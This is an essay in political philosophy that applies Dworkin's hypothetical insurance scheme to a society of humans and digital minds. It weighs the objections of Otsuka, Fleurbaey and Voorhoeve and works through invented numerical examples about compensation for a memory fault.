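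Suppose a budget of 320 billion units a year is split equally, and a human needs 30 units a year to survive while a digital mind needs a quarter of a unit. Eight billion humans would get 40 units each. If 8 billion digital minds joined them, everyone would get 20, which is too little for a human to live on. With 72 billion digital minds, everyone would get 4 units, enough to run a digital mind for sixteen years or keep a human alive for about seven weeks.

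Sharing the money according to how much good it does would be no better for humans, because the 30 units that support one human for a year could support 120 digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom describe the choice as between a year of life for a digital mind and a day for a human. They think a society could avoid this outcome only by favouring humans over digital minds with equal moral status and greater need, limiting how fast digital minds reproduce, or both.

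Insurance gives a reason to pay humans more without assuming that they matter more. All buyers have the same cover, and humans receive a payout because they have the insured condition, as blind people do under Dworkin's handicap policy. Digital minds would have their own claims for defects and short run-times.

But insurance needs enough buyers who earn more than they need. If 72 billion digital minds earn 100 units each, adding 25 units to every human's income takes less than 3 per cent of the digital minds' earnings. If they earn only the quarter-unit they need to keep running, the pool could take all of it and still give each human only 2.25 units. The digital minds would then stop running, so none could pay the next year's premium.

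## Whether cover nobody bought can justify the result

Suppose the insurance pool works as planned, and a human who can earn only 5 units a year receives enough to bring her income to 30. The digital minds keep about 97 each, and she would gladly swap incomes with any of them. When she complains, an official tells her that 30 is the floor she would have chosen without knowing whether she was human. She answers that she chose nothing. An imagined critic in Pomona College's course notes *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) makes the same protest: "I never exercised any options!"

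Someone born human can object that they never agreed to the policy, and that other minds are still much better off purely by luck. A digital mind with a fault that buyers would not have paid to repair can make the same objections, and it gets no payout at all.

### A contract nobody made

Dworkin himself objected to relying on hypothetical agreement in 1973, eight years before he proposed his insurance market. Rawls had asked what principles people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, and Dworkin replied in *The Original Position* that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If you did not know a painting's value on Monday, you might have agreed to sell it for $100. If you discover on Tuesday that it is worth far more, a court could not fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed on Monday.

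A lucky digital mind that has to pay for human incomes can use this argument as well. It is like the holder of a long-shot betting ticket in another of Dworkin's examples. Before the race, it might have made sense to sell the ticket for twice what it cost, but it doesn't follow that someone else may take it at that price when the horse is about to win.

Hypothetical agreement sometimes matters. A doctor who gives blood to an unconscious man can defend the decision by saying that the man would have consented. Dworkin accepts this defence because it concerns what the man wanted at that time and in those circumstances. But nobody has ever been in the circumstances that the insurance buyers are imagined to be in.

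Dworkin allowed another use for hypothetical agreements, which he illustrated with a game of poker. Halfway through a hand, two players find that the deck is a card short. One says that the other would have agreed in advance to throw in such a hand. That player means that throwing it in is so obviously fair that only someone about to win would object, not that the other has broken a promise.

Under hypothetical insurance, the claim to compensation has to come from the idea that people should have equal resources. The choices people would have made as buyers only determine how much is due. Courts similarly value a wrecked car at what a willing buyer would have paid for it, without treating that price as evidence that the owner agreed to sell.

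This answers the complaint about consent, but the painting example still raises a problem. Monday's price was too low because the seller did not know what the painting was worth. Insurance buyers also choose in ignorance, so it is unclear why their choices should measure what the unlucky ought to get once everyone knows who they are.

### Equality before and after luck

Philosophers call a judgment ex ante if it comes before anyone knows who is unlucky, and ex post if it comes after. In *Luck, insurance, and equality*, Otsuka (2002) argues that equality requires removing envy ex post. But he accepts that rich people who gamble with equal stakes have no complaint if they lose, and neither do people who turned down reasonably priced insurance that would have fully compensated them. Where no such insurance exists, though, he thinks an equal chance to buy something worse is not enough.

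In an invented example, ten minds have 100 units of resources each, and one of them has a memory fault. A mind without the fault has well-being equal to the square root of its resources, which is 10. The faulty mind has a well-being of 5, and extra cash would not raise it. The only policy on sale pays for a repair, which costs 500 units.

| What happens | Well-being of the nine other minds | Well-being of the mind with the fault |
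|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays for a repair | 10 | 5 |
| Everyone pays 50 for a repair costing 500 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Everyone pays 0.1 for a new cure costing 1 | Almost 10 | Almost 10 |

A buyer with a one in ten chance of having the fault can expect 9.5 without the repair and 7.1 with it, so the buyer declines. In this example, buyers would decline any repair that cost more than 97.5 units.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson worried that buyers might also leave out people with rare and severe disabilities, because the risk to each buyer would be so small. Knight, in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*, replies that rarer conditions are cheaper to cover. If only one mind in a million had the memory fault, the 500-unit repair would cost each buyer 0.0005 units. Knight is right that rarity is no reason to refuse cover. But the chance of needing the repair would shrink as much as the cost of covering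 it, so a careful buyer would still decline to cover any repair that cost more than about 100 units.

Ex post equality would require the 500-unit repair, even though the nine others would each lose 2.9 so that one could gain 2.1. Otsuka accepts that equality would mean "mutually shared misery" in a world with severe disabilities that are impossible or extremely expensive to compensate. But he sees equality as one value among several, so he does not conclude that a society must go that far. Dworkin cannot give this answer, because he thinks equality is the sovereign virtue of politics and rejects weighing it against other values. He therefore needs an account of equality that does not require the repair.

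In Dworkin's account, people should be in an equal position when they face a risk, but they need not be equal after it turns out well for some and badly for others. According to Bamford, Dworkin thought that imposing more equality than people would choose shows no real concern for anyone.

### The miracle cure

Suppose someone discovers the cure that costs one unit. Otsuka's own example is a horrible mental illness that strikes adults at random. At first the only treatment is expensive and barely works, and then a cheap cure appears. People had an equal chance to insure both before and after the discovery. If equality required only that, the cure would have made them no more equal, but Otsuka thinks it plainly did. In a later reply, he pointed to survivor guilt as a sign that people are troubled by others' bad luck even when nobody caused it.

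Dworkin denied that the cure improved equality. He said its discovery raised the new question of whether everyone had an equal chance to provide for it. If they did, equality was preserved but not increased.

Williams concedes in his half of the exchange with Otsuka that some readers will think this merely contradicts Otsuka, so he offers a reason for it. Justice can be deontic, concerning what we should do, or telic, concerning how good or bad a state of affairs is. If nobody can treat an illness, there is nothing we should do about it, so there is no deontic injustice. Rawls similarly said that the natural distribution of talents is neither just nor unjust, and that justice concerns how institutions deal with it. But a world with a cure may still be more just in the telic sense. That would explain what is wrong with a healthy man who is glad that no cure exists because he would otherwise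 have to help pay for it. Williams thinks Dworkin's theory is only about deontic justice.

This works well for a fault that nobody can repair. It helps less with the 500-unit repair, because society could pay for that and decides not to. Williams can say that society treats the mind justly by doing what buyers would have chosen, but Otsuka denies that claim.

Whether a cure is found also depends on how hard people look for one. In the example, each buyer would give up to 9.65 units for research that was certain to find the one-unit cure. If society could have found it for less and never tried, the faulty mind has a complaint that Dworkin would have to accept.

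### The clamshell lottery

Otsuka's other argument returns to the island. Dworkin said that the auction would have no appeal if the survivors started with different amounts of money. Suppose the auctioneer divides the clamshells into unequal piles, lets everyone insure against getting a small pile, and then assigns the piles at random. The survivors all face the same risk, yet the auction still seems unfair.

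Otsuka was thinking of inheritance, which Dworkin would keep but tax steeply, at a level set by hypothetical insurance. Dworkin answered that it is unequal for some people to start life with more because of gifts, but also unequal to tax gifts more heavily than other spending. Williams admits that this answer does not obviously meet the challenge.

Williams answers that nobody asked for the lottery. Survivors who enjoy gambling can do it after they receive their equal shares. He compares forcing the lottery on everyone to stealing their property and handing it out again at random, which would be unjust even if they could have bought theft insurance. He doubts that the result would be unjust if all the survivors had wanted such a lottery and had agreed to it before their ship was in danger.

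### Who should choose the risks

Williams also has a positive argument for judging ex ante, based on what Dworkin calls the principle of abstraction. Under this principle, people should be free to use their resources as they wish, except where limits are needed to protect people and property or to correct market flaws. An auctioneer who sells land only in plots big enough for a stadium is unfair to people who want a tennis court. Similarly, Williams argues, a society that insists on ex post equality makes everyone buy the same insurance policy, however bad a bargain they think it is. Before they knew which of them had the fault, all ten minds would have refused to give up half their wealth for the repair.

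Critics may reply that a gambler can stay out of a casino, but nobody can opt out of the risk of illness. Williams points out that staying out only protects people from becoming worse off than they were. They may still end up worse off than a neighbour who wins, which is the kind of disadvantage egalitarians care about. So anyone who objects to unavoidable risks of this kind should object to ordinary lotteries too.

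He adds a case in which someone has no reasonable alternative to taking a risk. A patient who will almost certainly die soon and painlessly can take a drug that may cure her or may cause a slow, painful death. Most people would say the choice is hers and that she can be held responsible for the result.

Even people with equal risks may not get what they want by choosing separately. *May a Government Mandate more Comprehensive Health Insurance than Citizens Want* (Voorhoeve, 2017) describes people who each have an even chance of serious illness or a long and healthy life. Medium cover gives the ill a well-being of 40 and the healthy 80, while large cover gives them 44 and 75. Anyone choosing alone would buy medium cover, because its average well-being is 60 rather than 59.5. Yet they might all prefer to live in a society where everyone had large cover, since smaller inequalities make it harder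 for some people to dominate others. Nobody can create that society by buying more cover alone, so they might all welcome a law requiring large cover. Buyers who might turn out to be humans among much richer digital minds would have a similar reason to want more cover than they would buy separately.

### A judge who knew who would lose

The economist Marc Fleurbaey thinks Dworkin's main mistake is judging ex ante, before anyone's luck is known. In *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets* (2007), he imagines a judge who knows in advance who will be unlucky. She would see the buyers' choices as guesses. A mind that declined cover and turned out to have the fault acted against its own interests. The buyers themselves would want her advice if they could get it.

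Nobody has this judge's knowledge, but Fleurbaey argues that we can often work out her verdict. For example, we may know that one mind in ten will have the fault without knowing which one. An impartial judge does not care which mind it is, so she needs only the final distribution of well-being, which we already know.

Fleurbaey does not want to ban risk. Some people enjoy a gamble so much that they don't regret it even when they lose, and he counts that enjoyment as part of how well their lives go. In one of his examples, everyone starts with equal wealth, and investors either double theirs or lose it all while cautious people keep what they have. Under one of his two proposed measures of equality, ruined investors get no help because they could have kept their money by being cautious. A mind with a built-in memory fault, by contrast, could not have avoided the fault by being cautious.

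He concludes that insurance markets work for replaceable property but not for harm to people, because buyers may leave such harm uncompensated or even choose reverse payouts.

But knowing who will lose does not tell the judge how much the winners should give up. She faces the same choice as the buyers, between nine minds at 10 with one at 5, and all ten at 7.1. Both of Fleurbaey's measures give absolute priority to the worst off, so he would have to pay for the repair at any price up to 750 units, the point at which all ten minds would be no better off than the faulty one was at the start. Williams rejects absolute priority because it ignores how much everyone else loses.

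A judge with a milder principle might refuse the 500-unit repair but pay for one that cost 120 units. The 120-unit repair would lower the nine other minds from 10 to 9.4 and raise the faulty one from 5 to 9.4. Insurance buyers would still decline to cover it, because their average would fall from 9.5 to 9.4. The case against relying on buyers' choices is most convincing for repairs like this, which cost only a little more than buyers would pay.

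### Risks that nobody faced

Dworkin's argument for insurance begins with people who all run the same risk of a disabling disease at forty and can buy cover against it. He then turns to a society where everyone already knows who will get the disease, so no insurer would cover those people. He thinks the cases are similar enough that the state should provide them with roughly what people would have bought in the first society.

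Williams's argument from freedom is weaker in this second step. Someone born with a condition never had a chance to choose their own risks, so full compensation would not take that choice away from them. It would limit what lucky people could do with their money, but the dispute is about how much of that money should be theirs.

Fleurbaey adds that people who take real risks live with their decisions for a while. A gambler enjoys hoping to win, and that hope is part of her life. Buyers behind a veil are more like souls taking out insurance before they enter their bodies, so no human has lived through a period of hoping to be born digital.

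A few minds could face such risks. Marta, who volunteered for the brain scan, knew beforehand that one patient would wake up on a server. A digital mind that agrees to be copied might know that one copy in ten will have a memory fault. Either could buy cover first, and Williams's argument would then apply to them, provided it is fair to hold a copy to what the original chose.

For everyone else, the insurance test treats different people as if they were one person's possible futures. Voorhoeve illustrates this with one person who is certain to be ill and another who is certain to be healthy. Choosing medium cover over large gives the healthy person 5 more units of well-being and the ill person 4 fewer. Someone with an even chance of either future could sensibly accept that trade, but it is much harder to justify to the person certain to be ill, because somebody far better off gets the benefit.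 Voorhoeve would choose large cover, but not an even larger policy that gave the ill person 1 more unit and the healthy person 10 fewer.

Hypothetical choices therefore still carry some weight. If buyers would reject a repair by a wide margin, as they would at 500 units, that is good evidence that the repair would burden everyone else too much. If they would narrowly reject it, as they would at 120, the faulty mind's lack of a choice seems a good enough reason to pay for it.

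### When a designer chose the outcome

"Luck" may be the wrong word for the memory fault. Suppose the designer could have prevented it by spending 5 units on every mind. Buyers would have paid for that, because each would have 95 units left and a well-being of 9.7, better than the 9.5 they could otherwise expect. Their refusal to pay for a 500-unit repair limits what the rest of society owes the mind once the fault exists, but it does not excuse the designer for creating it.

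Williams's reply to the miracle cure relies on facts that nobody could have changed, but a designer could have changed a mind's design. His reply to the clamshell lottery fits better. A designer who releases minds knowing that one in ten will have a serious fault is distributing unequal shares, and insurance does not make that just. If the designer gave a mind a poor memory on purpose, perhaps so that it would forget how its operator treated it, there was no lottery. The mind then has a claim against the designer, whatever buyers would have paid for cover.

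Nobody designed the human on the floor income to need food, but people built the machines that took over her work, and laws determine who owns them and keeps what they earn. If that ownership is fair, the official can at least tell her that she would have thought it worth insuring for 30 units. If it is unfair, she is also owed a share of the machines, because Dworkin's buyers start with equal wealth, which she never had.
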